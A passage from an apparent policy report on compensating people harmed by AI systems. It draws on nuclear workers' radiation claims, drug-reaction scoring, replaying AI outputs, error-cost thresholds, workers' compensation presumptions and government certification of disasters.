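For the faulty mammogram software, the RR is 150/100, or 1.5, and the formula again gives one third. The probability reaches 50 per cent when the exposure doubles the risk.

The United States uses this method for people who developed cancer after working in its nuclear weapons industry. The eCFR's *Guidelines for Determining Probability of Causation* (2002) requires the programme to pay if it is "at least as likely as not" that radiation at work caused the cancer. A worker can therefore win with a probability of exactly 50 per cent, which would not be enough in a vaccine claim.

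Scientists at NIOSH, the federal institute for occupational safety, first estimate the worker's radiation dose for each year. Claims officers enter the doses into a computer program, along with the type of cancer, the worker's sex and year of birth, the date of diagnosis and, for lung cancer, smoking history. Most of the program's risk models come from studies of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. The program adjusts for differences between the two groups, because the survivors received one sudden dose and many workers received small doses over years.

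All these inputs are uncertain, so the software draws plausible values at random and calculates a probability of causation, repeating this 2,000 times by default. Officials then use the upper 99 per cent credibility limit, the value that only 1 per cent of the results exceed. The programme pays compensation if this value is at least 50 per cent.

Suppose the central estimate of a worker's RR is 1.6. The probability of causation is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5 per cent, and a civil court with no other evidence would reject the claim. But if the upper limit of the RR is 2.4, the corresponding probability is 1.4/2.4, or 58.3 per cent, and the programme pays. If the central estimate is correct for 1,000 such workers, radiation caused 375 of their cancers and the programme makes 625 false awards.

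Better records can make a worker worse off under this rule. Another worker with the same central estimate but more precise dose records might have an upper limit of 1.9. The probability at that limit is 47.4 per cent, so this worker receives nothing. The rule protects people whose employers kept poor records. If applied to AI, it could also encourage firms to keep good records, as long as each firm paid for some of the awards made against it.

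Because of the random draws, a claim close to 50 per cent could also win or lose by luck. The CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, describes a procedure, effective from June 2006, under which officials rerun cases with an initial result of at least 45 but less than 52 per cent. Before that, they reran only those between 45 and 50 per cent, so they rechecked narrow losses but not narrow wins.

Other rules also favour the worker. If doctors know where a cancer has spread but not where it began, officials calculate the probability for each likely site and use the highest. Even so, most claims that go through the calculation fail. NIOSH's progress reports from the 2010s indicate that roughly three in ten completed dose estimates led to a probability of 50 per cent or more. This figure leaves out workers in groups that the programme exempts from dose calculation.

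AI exposure has no equivalent of a radiation dose. Hours spent talking to a chatbot might matter much less than what it wrote in one reply. Screening software is easier to study, because each scan is a separate exposure and researchers can measure how often radiologists miss tumours with each version. If a study found an RR of 1.5 for a faulty version, with an upper limit of 2.1, the probability of causation at the upper limit would be 52 per cent. Every woman whose radiologist had missed a tumour while using that version would then qualify for payment under the nuclear workers' rule.

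### Harms that the formula leaves out

The epidemiologists Greenland and Robins argue in *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (2000) that the formula can understate how often an exposure causes harm. The formula counts only excess cases, but an exposure may also bring forward an illness that the person would have developed later.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 unexposed people develop a cancer by the age of 70, compared with 160 of every 1,000 exposed people. The RR is 1.6 and the formula gives 37.5 per cent. Now suppose the radiation caused the 60 extra cases and also brought on 50 of the other 100 five years early. It would have harmed 110 of the 160 people, or 69 per cent, yet the number of cases by age 70 would be the same. The 99 per cent limit does not solve this problem, because it allows for uncertainty about the size of the excess but not for people who fell ill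 sooner. Greenland and Robins conclude that population data cannot establish the true probability without further assumptions about how the disease develops.

A similar problem arises when AI helps some people and harms others. The mammogram example assumed that the faulty software helped nobody. If it instead enabled radiologists to find 30 tumours they would otherwise have missed, only 70 of the original 100 misses would remain. The software would then have caused 80 of the 150 total misses, and the probability of causation would be 53 per cent instead of 33. A civil court would allow every claim instead of none.

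The formula does not work for software that improves results overall. Suppose missed tumours fall from 100 to 80 per 1,000 because the software prevents 50 misses and causes 30. The RR is 0.8, which gives a meaningless probability of minus 25 per cent, although the software caused 30 of the 80 misses. Researchers can instead have radiologists read the same scans with and without the software, a long time apart, and count the changes in each direction. Some changes would be due to chance, so researchers would also need to measure how often radiologists change their readings when nothing else has changed.

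### Scoring suspected drug reactions

Drug regulators receive many reports of patients who took a medicine and then fell ill, but they rarely have a relative risk for that drug and illness. Many sort these reports into categories devised by the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden. A reaction is "certain" if the timing fits, no disease or other drug can explain it, the patient improved after stopping the drug, and the reaction is a recognised effect. The reviewer may also require that the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again. It is "probable" if the patient improved after stopping and other causes are unlikely, and "possible" if the timing fits but something else could explain it. It is "unlikely" if the timing fits poorly and other explanations are plausible. Two more categories cover cases that need more data and cases that nobody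 can assess.

Naranjo and colleagues (1981), in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions*, turned similar considerations into ten scored questions. The total classifies a reaction as definite (nine or more), probable (five to eight), possible (one to four) or doubtful (zero or less). To test the score, two physicians and four pharmacists assessed 63 suspected reactions. When they used only their judgement and the category definitions, any two of them agreed in 38 to 63 per cent of cases. With the score, they agreed in 83 to 92 per cent.

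Later results were less impressive. Gallagher and colleagues (2011), who were developing a rival method, asked seven assessors to apply the Naranjo score to 40 hospital cases. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They rated a reaction as definite in only 8 of 280 judgements. Doctors seldom give patients a suspected drug again or test them with a placebo, so several questions usually earn no points and high scores are hard to reach.

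Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy, since assessors can all make the same mistake. Researchers usually cannot independently establish the true cause, so they cannot check how often a "probable" reaction was due to the drug. A Naranjo score of seven does not mean a 70 per cent probability of causation.

A programme can set procedures for handling some disagreements among reviewers. According to *Spectrum and Incidence of Adverse Reactions Post Immunization in the Taiwanese Population*, at least two medical experts independently review each claim in Taiwan's vaccine programme, and a third joins them if they disagree.

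### A score sheet for AI

Five of Naranjo's questions can be adapted to AI. The sheet below is an invented example that keeps the original points, with one exception. Naranjo's score deducts only one point if the reaction began before the patient took the drug. On this sheet, a claim fails if the harm began before the AI was involved, because a cause cannot come after its effect.

| Question | Yes | No | Unknown |
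|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: did someone receive the AI output before making the decision that led to the harm? | +2 | Claim fails | 0 |
| Known failure: have tests or other reports shown this version making this kind of error? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Replay: does the same version repeat the error when given the same input? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Other causes: would the harm probably have happened anyway? | −1 | +2 | 0 |
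| Recurrence: did similar harms keep occurring until someone fixed or withdrew the system, and then stop? | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is eight. A programme might treat six or more as probable, three to five as possible, and anything lower as doubtful.

Suppose the hospital's log shows that the woman's radiologist opened the software's rating before recording a negative reading (+2). The provider has since confirmed that this version misses small tumours in dense breast tissue, and hers was such a tumour (+1). An engineer runs the original scan through an archived copy of the software, which again rates it as clear (+2). The hospital's expert testifies that the tumour was so faint that most radiologists would have missed it without the software (−1). The hospital still uses the same version, so there is no evidence on recurrence (0). The total is four, so the claim is only "possible".

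The software's error is now beyond serious doubt, but the claim depends on what the radiologist would have done without the rating. An official could test this with a panel of 20 other radiologists, hiding the scan among ordinary ones so that nobody expects a tumour. Ten would see the scan with the "clear" rating and ten would see it without. If seven of those shown the rating missed the tumour, compared with two of the others, the official could reasonably change the answer on other causes to "no", which would raise the total to seven and make the claim probable.

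The panel's results also give an RR of 7/2, or 3.5, so the probability of causation is 2.5/3.5, or 71 per cent. Twenty readers are too few for a precise estimate, and a panel this size would cost too much for small claims. But one panel could be enough for many claims that involve the same software version and similar tumours.

The example also shows a weakness in the score. The questions on known failures and replay both concern whether the software made an error, and can together add three points even if the radiologist ignored the rating. A programme should therefore use the score to organise the evidence and identify what is missing, and require a separate written finding on whether the output affected the outcome.

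### When replay works and when it fails

Replaying an input is like giving a patient a suspected drug again. The vaccine advisory commission, whose ranking Rizek presented, places that kind of evidence just below laboratory findings. Replaying an input to software is usually cheaper and safer than giving a patient the drug again, and an investigator can repeat it with one detail changed, such as the applicant's gender on a CV.

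The method works best for software that always gives the same output for the same input, but chatbots and agents usually include some randomness. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in five per cent of replies to a question, a single replay would miss the problem 95 per cent of the time, and an investigator would need 59 replays to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. One harmless reply should therefore count as "unknown" rather than "no" on the score sheet. A harmless replay is not evidence against a dangerous reply that appears in the user's saved conversation, and if no record exists, a dangerous replay shows only that the chatbot could have given such advice.

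If the provider has since changed the model, its hidden instructions or the documents it searches, the investigator is testing a different system. A correct answer from the new version may mean that the provider fixed the fault or that the fault never existed. The investigator therefore needs the original version, its settings and everything it had access to at the time of the incident.

An agent's actions are even harder to replay because the world it acts on changes. To replay the egg purchase by OpenAI's Operator, an investigator would need the grocery site's prices and stock from that day, and a simulated copy of the site to avoid making another real purchase. In a long conversation, if the replayed chatbot words a reply differently, nobody knows what the user would have written next. For claims about self-harm, investigators can test how a chatbot responds to a saved message, but they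 cannot replay the effect of that response on the person.

Once a provider withdraws a model, outsiders may be unable to run it. A programme could require providers to keep a working copy at an independent laboratory until the deadline for claims has passed. The laboratory should also run the replays, because a provider that tests its own model can choose the settings and the number of attempts. The original files are easier to obtain for models that anyone can download, but the deployer would still have to preserve its own instructions and settings.

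## Choosing how much error to accept, and of which kind

A replay and a panel of radiologists can give an official a probability of causation, such as the 71 per cent in the mammogram example. Someone still has to decide how high that probability must be before the programme pays. The answer depends on how much worse it is to refuse a person AI injured than to pay a person it did not injure.

### From two costs to a threshold

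Let *p* be the probability of causation. Count the cost of a false award as 1 and the cost of a false denial as *w*. If an official pays a claim, the award is false with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*. If the official refuses, the refusal is wrong with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *w* × *p*. Paying is cheaper when 1 − *p* is less than *w* × *p*, which rearranges to:

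*p* > 1 / (1 + *w*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *w* is 1 and the threshold is 50 per cent, as in a civil court. If a false denial is three times as bad as a false award, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. In the original mammogram example each woman's probability was one third, so the programme should pay if *w* is more than 2. The earlier counts lead to the same answer, because paying everyone produces 100 false awards and paying no one produces 50 false denials, and these are equally bad when *w* is 2.

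*w* is also the largest number of false awards that a programme should accept for each correct one. When GAO criticised HHS for never defining how many unrelated vaccine awards would be too many, it was in effect asking for *w*. A programme's existing rules can imply a value. The nuclear workers' programme uses the upper credibility limit, so it can pay a worker whose central estimate is only 37.5 per cent, which makes sense only if *w* is at least 1.7.

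The same formula works for other decisions if a needless report or a wrongful penalty replaces the false award. The values below are invented, except for the last, which follows the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

| Decision | Cost of acting when AI was not the cause | *w* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a report | Some staff time | 19 | 5% |
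| Open an investigation | Weeks of work for the regulator and the firm | 4 | 20% |
| Pay compensation | One award, which the whole industry shares | 2 | 33% |
| Punish a firm | A penalty for harm the firm did not cause | 0.1 | 91% |

Reporting rules can use the involvement test when nobody has an estimate of *p*. Officials who have an estimate should record it. At these values, a probability of 40 per cent would justify a report, an investigation and an award, but not a fine, and a reader could not tell that from a file containing only the words "caused by AI".

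For compensation, *w* depends on what else the claimant can fall back on. A false denial harms a patient in New Zealand, where the country's scheme may pay anyway, less than it harms an uninsured American. No study can settle the value of *w*, because it is a judgement about whose losses matter more. Legislators should therefore choose it openly instead of leaving it to whoever drafts the table.

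### A hypothetical fund with 10,000 claims

An official can use the threshold to decide a single claim. Choosing between a presumption table and individual inquiry also requires knowing how much it costs to decide a claim under each.

Suppose a fund receives 10,000 claims, and AI caused the harm in 3,000 of them. Each award is $50,000. Officials using a table pay 85 per cent of the true claims and reject 75 per cent of the others, and each decision costs $1,000. Officials who investigate each case reject 90 per cent of the false claims but pay only 70 per cent of the true ones, because many claimants lack the records to prove causation. Each investigation costs $20,000.

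| | Presumption table | Individual inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Correct awards | 2,550 | 2,100 |
| False denials | 450 | 900 |
| False awards | 1,750 | 700 |
| Paid in awards | $215 million | $140 million |
| Cost of deciding | $10 million | $200 million |
| Total spending | $225 million | $340 million |

The table produces 2,200 errors against 1,600 for individual inquiry, yet the fund spends $115 million less. Total spending is a poor basis for comparison, though, because correct awards are what the fund is for. A better measure adds the cost of deciding to the cost of the errors, with each false award counted as $50,000 and each false denial as *w* × $50,000. In millions of dollars:

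- Table: 10 + 87.5 + 22.5*w* = 97.5 + 22.5*w*
- Individual inquiry: 200 + 35 + 45*w* = 235 + 45*w*

The table is cheaper for any value of *w*.

Suppose the table's simple conditions attract another 12,000 claims from people whom AI did not injure, and individual inquiry attracts none. These claimants may sincerely blame an AI system because they fell ill after using it. Officials would pay a quarter of the new claims, adding $150 million in false awards and $12 million in handling costs. Almost two thirds of the table's 7,300 awards would then be false. The table's total would become 259.5 + 22.5*w*, which is lower than the total for individual inquiry only if *w* exceeds 24.5/22.5, or about 1.1.

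Even if *w* were slightly above 1.1, the case for opening the fund would be weak. Paying nobody costs nothing to administer and produces 3,000 false denials, for a total of 150*w*. With the extra claims included, the table does better than paying nobody only if *w* is above about 2.0, and individual inquiry does better only if *w* is above about 2.2.

The comparison depends heavily on the cost of an investigation. If good logs cut that cost from $20,000 to $5,000, then with the extra claims the table would be the better choice only if *w* exceeded 7.8.

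The example also shows how expensive a second route can be. Without the extra claims, the table rejects 5,700 people, 450 of whom have true claims. Investigating all of them at $20,000 each, with the same accuracy as before, would cost $114 million. It would lead to awards for 315 true claims and 525 false ones, which is worthwhile only if *w* is nearly 9 or higher. A programme with costs like these should limit full investigations to very large losses and near misses, such as the woman whose tumour was found two months late.

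### COVID-19 claims in California and Texas

Presumptions for COVID-19 give some evidence on acceptance rates and on whether a presumption leads to more claims. Workers' compensation, the no-fault insurance that American employers carry for injuries at work, normally requires a worker to show that an illness came from the job, but few people can prove where they caught a virus. In May 2020 California's governor ordered a temporary presumption, backdated to 19 March, for people who worked outside their homes. A law, SB 1159, then created two rebuttable presumptions for illnesses from 6 July. The "frontline" presumption covered health workers, firefighters and police, and the "outbreak" presumption covered other people who tested positive during an outbreak at their workplace.

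Quigley, Dworsky and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 in the California Workers’ Compensation System*, a RAND evaluation for the state, measured how often insurers and employers initially denied these claims:

| Date of illness | Frontline jobs | Other jobs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 18 March 2020, no presumption | 36% | 55% | 44% |
| 19 March to 5 July 2020, temporary presumption | 19% | 33% | 26% |
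| 6 July 2020 to 30 June 2021, SB 1159 | 18% | 46% | 34% |

Denials of other injury claims rose only from 13 to 14 per cent when the temporary presumption began, so something specific to COVID-19 had changed. The presumption is the obvious explanation, but the earliest figures are an unreliable baseline because tests were scarce and there were few claims. CHSWC (2024), the state commission that requested the evaluation, counted about 3,600 for the entire first quarter.

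July 2020 allows a better comparison because the rules then began to differ between groups of workers. The denial rate rose by 13 percentage points among workers who moved to the narrower outbreak presumption and barely changed among frontline workers, whose presumption stayed broad. But the law changed more than the burden of proof. It required employers to report positive tests, some of which may have become claims that no worker meant to file. It also shortened the time for investigating a claim, which some claims administrators thought led to more denials.

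The clearest evidence comes from the end of the presumptions, which lapsed on 1 January 2024, as Sullivan on Comp's *Special Report* explains. In CHSWC's monthly figures, the denial rate stayed between 25 and 32 per cent in 2023, then jumped from 31 per cent in December to 42 per cent in January. It remained between 38 and 53 per cent for the next seven months. Far fewer people were filing by then, and their cases may have differed, but gradual changes in the disease or in testing would not explain a jump in the month the presumptions lapsed.

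Most denials under SB 1159 seem to have had little to do with where the worker caught the virus. Quigley and colleagues cite an industry survey of 29 claims administrators, covering late 2020, in which 58 per cent of denied claims lacked a positive laboratory test. In data from an insurance pool for public employers, administrators accepted 96 per cent of claims with a positive test and denied 95 per cent of those without one. Under the presumption, administrators largely decided claims by whether a worker was infected rather than where. They would probably have paid a police officer who caught the virus at a family party and refused a nurse who caught it on the ward but never had a test. We cannot tell from the acceptance rate how many cases of either kind there were.

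It is equally hard to say how many claims the presumptions attracted. Californians filed 142,033 COVID-19 claims in the 18 months to June 2021, about 15 per cent of all workers' compensation claims, and nearly 347,000 by the end of 2024. Claims rose and fell with infections, and the evaluation could not separate the law's effect from the epidemic's.

The costs were low, but emergency policies make them a poor guide to a normal year. For claims filed between July 2020 and June 2021, wage-replacement and other cash benefits averaged $1,477 per frontline COVID-19 claim and $1,632 per other frontline claim. In other jobs, they averaged $595 per COVID-19 claim and $1,385 per other claim. Medical payments averaged $653 per COVID-19 claim and $1,964 per other claim. These averages include denied claims, and four fifths of COVID-19 claims had no medical bill because health insurers and special paid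 leave covered much of the loss. The figures compare COVID-19 with other injuries, so they do not measure how much the presumptions added to costs.

Texas came closer to an experiment, because it let some people have the same claim decided under two different rules. A law of June 2021 created a rebuttable presumption for first responders and prison officers, and allowed those whose claims had already been denied to ask for a new decision. Luintel (2022) reports in *An Overview of COVID-19 Claims in the Texas Workers’ Compensation System* that insurers had initially denied a third of this group's 45,361 claims. The state wrote to more than 14,000 people about the new right. Only 178 applied, about 1 per cent of those eligible, and insurers accepted 62 per cent of these claims the second time.

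The 62 per cent figure does not represent everyone, since people with stronger cases or larger losses were probably more likely to apply. Half of the cash benefits paid on these claims were death benefits. The very low response matters more for the hypothetical fund, because it shows that a presumption does not always attract many claims, even when the state advertises it by post. But many of these workers had probably recovered and had little left to claim, so a fund offering $50,000 could expect far more interest. By August 2022, payments on all of the roughly 90,000 COVID-19 claims in Texas totalled $121.6 million.

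### Cancer among firefighters

The change for American federal firefighters was larger. In April 2022 the Department of Labor relaxed the evidence they needed to connect certain cancers, heart conditions and lung diseases with their work. The department's *US Department of Labor announces updates to better address federal firefighters* says it accepted about 29 per cent of such claims before the change and more than 90 per cent of those it processed by February 2023. Context reported that the rate was 94 per cent by mid-August, so the high early rate did not come only from deciding easy claims first.

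The new rule almost certainly caused most of this rise, because the firefighters' illnesses could not have changed so much in 16 months. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Serving federal firefighters hurt on the job* (2025) explains that, under the current version, officials treat a qualifying illness as work-related without asking for further medical evidence of the cause. The department receives about 175 of these claims a year, so the change means roughly 165 awards a year instead of 50. The announcement does not give the cost of these awards.

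Some of the 115 additional awards prevent false denials, and the others are false awards. Epidemiology gives a rough idea of the split. Daniels and colleagues at NIOSH followed nearly 30,000 firefighters in San Francisco, Chicago and Philadelphia and found 9 per cent more cancers than in the general population, a relative risk of 1.09. That gives a probability of causation of 8 per cent. A presumption for every cancer would then produce about 11 false awards for each correct one, and would be justified only if *w* were above 11. The firefighters' risk of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, was about 2.3 times the usual rate, which gives a probability of 56 per cent.

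These estimates may be too low, because people healthy enough to become firefighters would otherwise have less disease than average, and because the formula ignores cancers that the work brought on early. Still, the number of false awards depends far more on which cancers are listed than on how officials handle individual claims.

State presumptions have often had much less effect on acceptance. In Texas, insurers denied 146 of 168 cancer claims by firefighters and emergency medical workers between 2012 and October 2018 despite a state presumption, according to Insurance Journal (2018). In most of these cases the insurer argued that the presumption did not apply, for instance because of the type of cancer, the claimant's smoking or the length of service. In Maine, insurers initially denied 98 per cent of firefighters' cancer claims after a presumption took effect in 2009, and just over a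 third of claimants eventually received anything, according to WorkCompCentral (2025). The 98 per cent figure exaggerates the problem because insurers there can deny a claim while still investigating it and pay later, as the Bangor Daily News (2023) explains.

By March 2021, Arizona's insurers had accepted 55 per cent and denied 26 per cent of 58 first-responder cancer claims, according to the Industrial Commission of Arizona's *First Responder Cancer Claims* (2021). These figures don't show that Arizona has a better presumption than Texas, because the states count different workers, cancers and stages of a claim, and the numbers are small. Vermont's firefighters filed nine cancer claims in two years, according to the Vermont Department of Financial Regulation (2026). With so few cases, two or three unusual ones could look like the effect of a new law.

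The difference between the federal and Texan results suggests that a presumption changes outcomes when its conditions leave little to argue about. An AI table that required "significant" use of the software, or excluded patients with "other risk factors", would lead to disputes like those that Texan firefighters faced.

### Paying part of the award

All the rules so far pay the full award or nothing. A programme could instead multiply the award by the probability of causation. With a $50,000 award and a probability of one third, each of the 150 women in the mammogram example would receive about $16,700. The total would be $2.5 million, which equals the loss of the 50 women the software harmed. A 50 per cent threshold would pay nothing, and a 25 per cent threshold would pay $7.5 million. If the provider has to fund the awards for its own faulty software, proportional payment charges it the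 amount of the loss the software caused.

The women might not agree that this is the right result. The 50 whom the software harmed would each recover a third of their loss, and the other 100 would receive money for tumours that radiologists would have missed anyway. Proportional payment also cannot beat the best all-or-nothing rule on the cost measure used above. If the programme pays a fraction *f* of the award, the expected cost is *f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *f*)*wp*. This changes at a constant rate as *f* increases, so it is lowest when the programme pays everything or nothing.

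That result assumes that losing a whole award is exactly twice as bad as losing half. For an individual it is probably worse than that, because the first part of an award may cover the rent and the last part may go into savings. If the cost of an error grows with its square, so that losing everything is four times as bad as losing half, the cheapest fraction is:

*f* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

When *w* is 1, this equals *p*, which is ordinary proportional payment. When *w* is 2 and *p* is one third, each woman should receive half the award.

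A British scheme for nuclear workers with cancer uses a compromise of this kind. It pays the full award when the probability of causation is at least 50 per cent. Below that, the payment falls in steps to three quarters, half and then a quarter of the award, and workers below 20 per cent receive nothing. A lower limit is useful because a 2 per cent claim on a $50,000 award would be worth $1,000, as much as the hypothetical fund spends on handling it. With the steps, a worker at 49 per cent loses a quarter of the award instead of all of it, so there is less reason to fight over one percentage point.

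Proportional payment needs an estimate, trusted by both sides, of the probability that the AI caused the harm. It would suit patients whose scans went through the same faulty software, once researchers had measured the software's effect. For suicides after conversations with a chatbot, nobody has a credible estimate, so the method would not be suitable. It would also be unsuitable for purchases by an AI agent, because the log usually shows what happened and a partial payment would be wrong. Nor does it help officials with all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to order a recall.

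### Finding out how often decisions are wrong

Officials can count the claims a programme approves and refuses, but they can rarely tell how many of those decisions were wrong. If they had a reliable way to find the true cause, they would already have used it to decide the claim.

Appeals are a poor substitute, because few people who are refused make one. Texan firefighters won nearly 65 per cent of their workers' compensation appeals over six years, but fewer than a fifth of those refused had disputed the decision, according to Claims Journal's *Cancer-Stricken Texas Firefighters Often Denied Workers’ Comp* (2018). Suppose 100 people are refused, 20 appeal and 13 win. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the number of false denials could be anywhere from 13 to 93, depending on the 80 who did not appeal. People may give up because they are ill or because they fear a fight with their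 employer. Houston sued one firefighter after she had won her appeal. Disputes were even rarer for COVID-19 claims in Texas, where insurers denied more than 22,000 claims from people with a positive test or diagnosis and the state received 207 disputes. False awards are even harder to find through appeals, since nobody who receives one has a reason to appeal.

Blind re-decision is a better routine check. The programme draws a random sample of closed cases, removes the outcome and the first official's reasoning, and gives each file to a second official. If the two disagree in 20 per cent of cases, at least one must be wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 10 per cent. With 400 files, the estimate of disagreement would be accurate to within about four percentage points, which is enough to show that a rule is too vague or that one office is stricter than another.

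There is no matching upper limit on error, because two officials, like two assessors using the Naranjo score, can make the same mistake. Two officials applying an 18-month window would both refuse the woman whose tumour appeared after 20 months, but their agreement would not show whether the software caused the delay.

Population studies can sometimes estimate the total number of errors without identifying the individual ones. For instance, a study of the faulty mammogram software could show that about two thirds of the awards were false. *Industrial Cancers in California's Workers' Compensation System* (Dworsky and Rutter, 2020) recommends linking claims to outside records such as the state cancer registry, which hold better information on the type and stage of each cancer. Similar links could show an AI fund how many eligible patients never file.

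AI also allows a test that vaccine and cancer programmes cannot run. Some claims will come with a full log that settles a fact, such as whether the radiologist had recorded a negative reading before opening the software's rating. The programme could hide those logs from officials, have them decide the claims from the remaining evidence, and compare their findings with the logs. This would measure the officials' accuracy on that fact, but not on whether the radiologist would have found the tumour unaided. Hospitals that keep complete logs may also be more careful in other ways, so the error rate for claims without logs could be higher than the rate measured.

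## Certifying whole events and groups of claimants

When hundreds of claims concern the same software fault, a programme that decides each one separately has to repeat the same investigation and may reach different answers. It can instead issue a causal certification, an official decision that a whole event or group of harms counts as caused by a named source. Congress has created procedures like this for terrorist attacks, nuclear accidents, radiation exposure and job losses from trade.

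### When one decision can cover many claims

Certification makes sense when the claims raise a question that has the same answer for every claimant. Suppose 1,000 women had tumours missed at hospitals that used the same version of the mammogram software. A laboratory can test whether that version overlooks small tumours, and the result will apply to all 1,000 claims. Since the test cannot show whether each woman's radiologist would have seen her tumour without the software, the programme could certify the fault and leave that second question to the individual claims, or to a presumption.

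If proving the fault accounts for half of a $20,000 investigation, proving it once instead of 1,000 times saves almost $10 million. But errors then no longer average out. If 1,000 officials working independently each had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about the fault, about 100 women would get the wrong answer. If one official decides for everyone, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 1,000 will. The expected number of errors is the same, but a fund might not survive getting all 1,000 wrong. A certifier should therefore spend far more on the shared question than any single claim would justify, and let others challenge the answer, which two of the four American procedures do not allow.

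| | Terrorism insurance | Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | Special Exposure Cohort | Trade Adjustment Assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Treasury Secretary, after consulting two other cabinet members | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | HHS Secretary, with advice from NIOSH and an outside board | Department of Labor |
| Main criteria | Dangerous act meant to coerce the public or government, with insured losses above $5 million | Substantial radiation and substantial damage beyond the site | Doses that nobody can estimate accurately enough, and a reasonable likelihood of harm | Imports "contributed importantly" to job losses, or the employer moved production abroad |
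| Deadline | None | 90 days after public notice, extendable | 180 days for NIOSH's evaluation, then further stages | 40 days |
| Record | Public notice of the decision | Staff report and published finding | Published evaluation and public board meetings | Published decision with reasons, but the firm's data stay confidential |
| Challenge | None | None | Review within HHS | Reconsideration, then the Court of International Trade |
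| Status | Expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it | In force | Active | No new certifications since July 2022 |

### The Boston Marathon bombing

In April 2013 two bombs at the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured hundreds. The US Treasury never certified the attack as an act of terrorism.

Most American insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, so in 2002 Congress created a programme that requires insurers to offer the cover to businesses and commits the government to share very large losses. Many insurance policies define terrorism as an act that the Treasury Secretary has certified. Businesses that bought terrorism cover therefore need a certification to be paid, while those that declined it are better off without one, because standard policies generally exclude certified acts (Insurance Journal, 2015). According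 to WGBH, one Boston business owner who had bought the cover claimed $9,000, but the insurer refused to pay because the Secretary had not certified any act, and the owner cancelled the policy.

The Secretary could not have certified the bombing, whatever the motive, because the law required at least $5 million in insured losses on the relevant policies. Massachusetts officials cited in GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020) put those losses at $2.1 million. At the time, insurers could not tell whether the Treasury had doubts about the bombers' motive, had found the losses too small, or was still looking into the attack. Seventeen months later, a spokesperson said only that the Secretary "has not determined" that there had been an act of terrorism.

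The Treasury has since adopted rules on communication, but they still do not require the Secretary to start a review. Once a review starts, officials must announce it within 30 days and then publish regular updates. GAO found that staff may examine an event internally and drop it without telling anyone, as they did after Boston. All five insurers GAO interviewed wanted better communication, and most feared breaking state prompt-payment laws while they waited. In Britain, the Treasury has 21 days to decide whether to certify an attack after the terrorism insurance pool asks it to. The limit was ten days until 2015, when officials extended it because the police needed longer to establish whether an event was terrorism.

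Congress may soon impose a deadline. Under a House bill (Congressional Record, 2026), the Secretary would have 90 days from the public notice to decide, extendable to a year after the damage. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the act would become ineligible. The Treasury would also have to explain each year why it had not certified the acts it reviewed. The Senate passed a different version on 28 September 2026, and the two chambers still had to agree on a text (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). No Secretary has ever certified an act, so the procedure is untested.

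An AI certifier could avoid the confusion over Boston by publishing its finding on cause separately from its finding on the size of the loss. For example, it could state that AI caused an event but that the losses were too small for federal support. Insurers, victims and investigators could then use the finding on cause. A refusal to certify without that explanation could be mistaken for a finding that AI was not responsible.

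### Three Mile Island

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can declare a reactor accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The companies involved then lose several legal defences, for example that they took reasonable care or that the victim sued too late. Claimants still have to prove that radiation caused their injuries.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 was the most serious accident up to then at a licensed American plant, so that summer the NRC began considering, without waiting for a petition, whether it was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Under NRC's *Determination of extraordinary nuclear occurrence* (1968), an accident counts as not extraordinary if the agency makes no finding within 90 days of its public notice, but the agency may extend the deadline. It did so twice, first to 14 March 1980 and then to 18 April. NRC (1980)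 then ruled that the accident did not qualify because it did not meet the first criterion, which concerns radiation outside the plant.

The event fell far short of the criterion, which requires, for instance, a dose of 20 rem to someone's whole body. The highest estimates for anyone off the site were around 0.1 rem. The agency could probably have given a provisional answer months earlier.

Public Citizen was the advocacy group behind a petition from five local residents. Its *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) attacks the NRC for taking 21 years to reply. The complaint is only partly fair. According to a notice the NRC published in 2000, officials had treated the request for a declaration as a comment on their own inquiry, which ended in 1980. The NRC did not formally deny the rest of the petition, or withdraw proposed amendments to the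 rules, until 2000. Still, the residents should not have had to work out for themselves that part of their petition had already been decided.

A declaration might not have helped the residents much anyway. About 2,000 sued, and the ten whose claims the courts treated as test cases lost because they could not show that they had received enough radiation, which they would have needed to show even with a declaration. "Extraordinary" sounds like a judgement on how much people suffered, so a refusal sounds like an insult. An AI programme should choose a name that describes what its certification decides, such as "confirmed fault in version 3.2".

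The 90-day default is also risky because, if silence means refusal, delay helps whoever opposes the certification. In AI cases, that party will often hold the logs. A fairer default would have the claims decided individually, without a finding either way, and would pause the 90-day period while a firm is withholding records.

### Nuclear workers whose doses nobody can estimate

The calculation for nuclear workers described earlier requires a radiation dose, and some employers kept such poor records that no one can estimate it. Since 2000 the law has allowed the government to place these workers in a Special Exposure Cohort. The HHS Secretary can add a whole group if NIOSH cannot estimate its members' doses with sufficient accuracy and the radiation may have endangered their health. Members who develop one of 22 listed cancers then receive compensation without a dose estimate, usually on proof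 of 250 days' work at the site.

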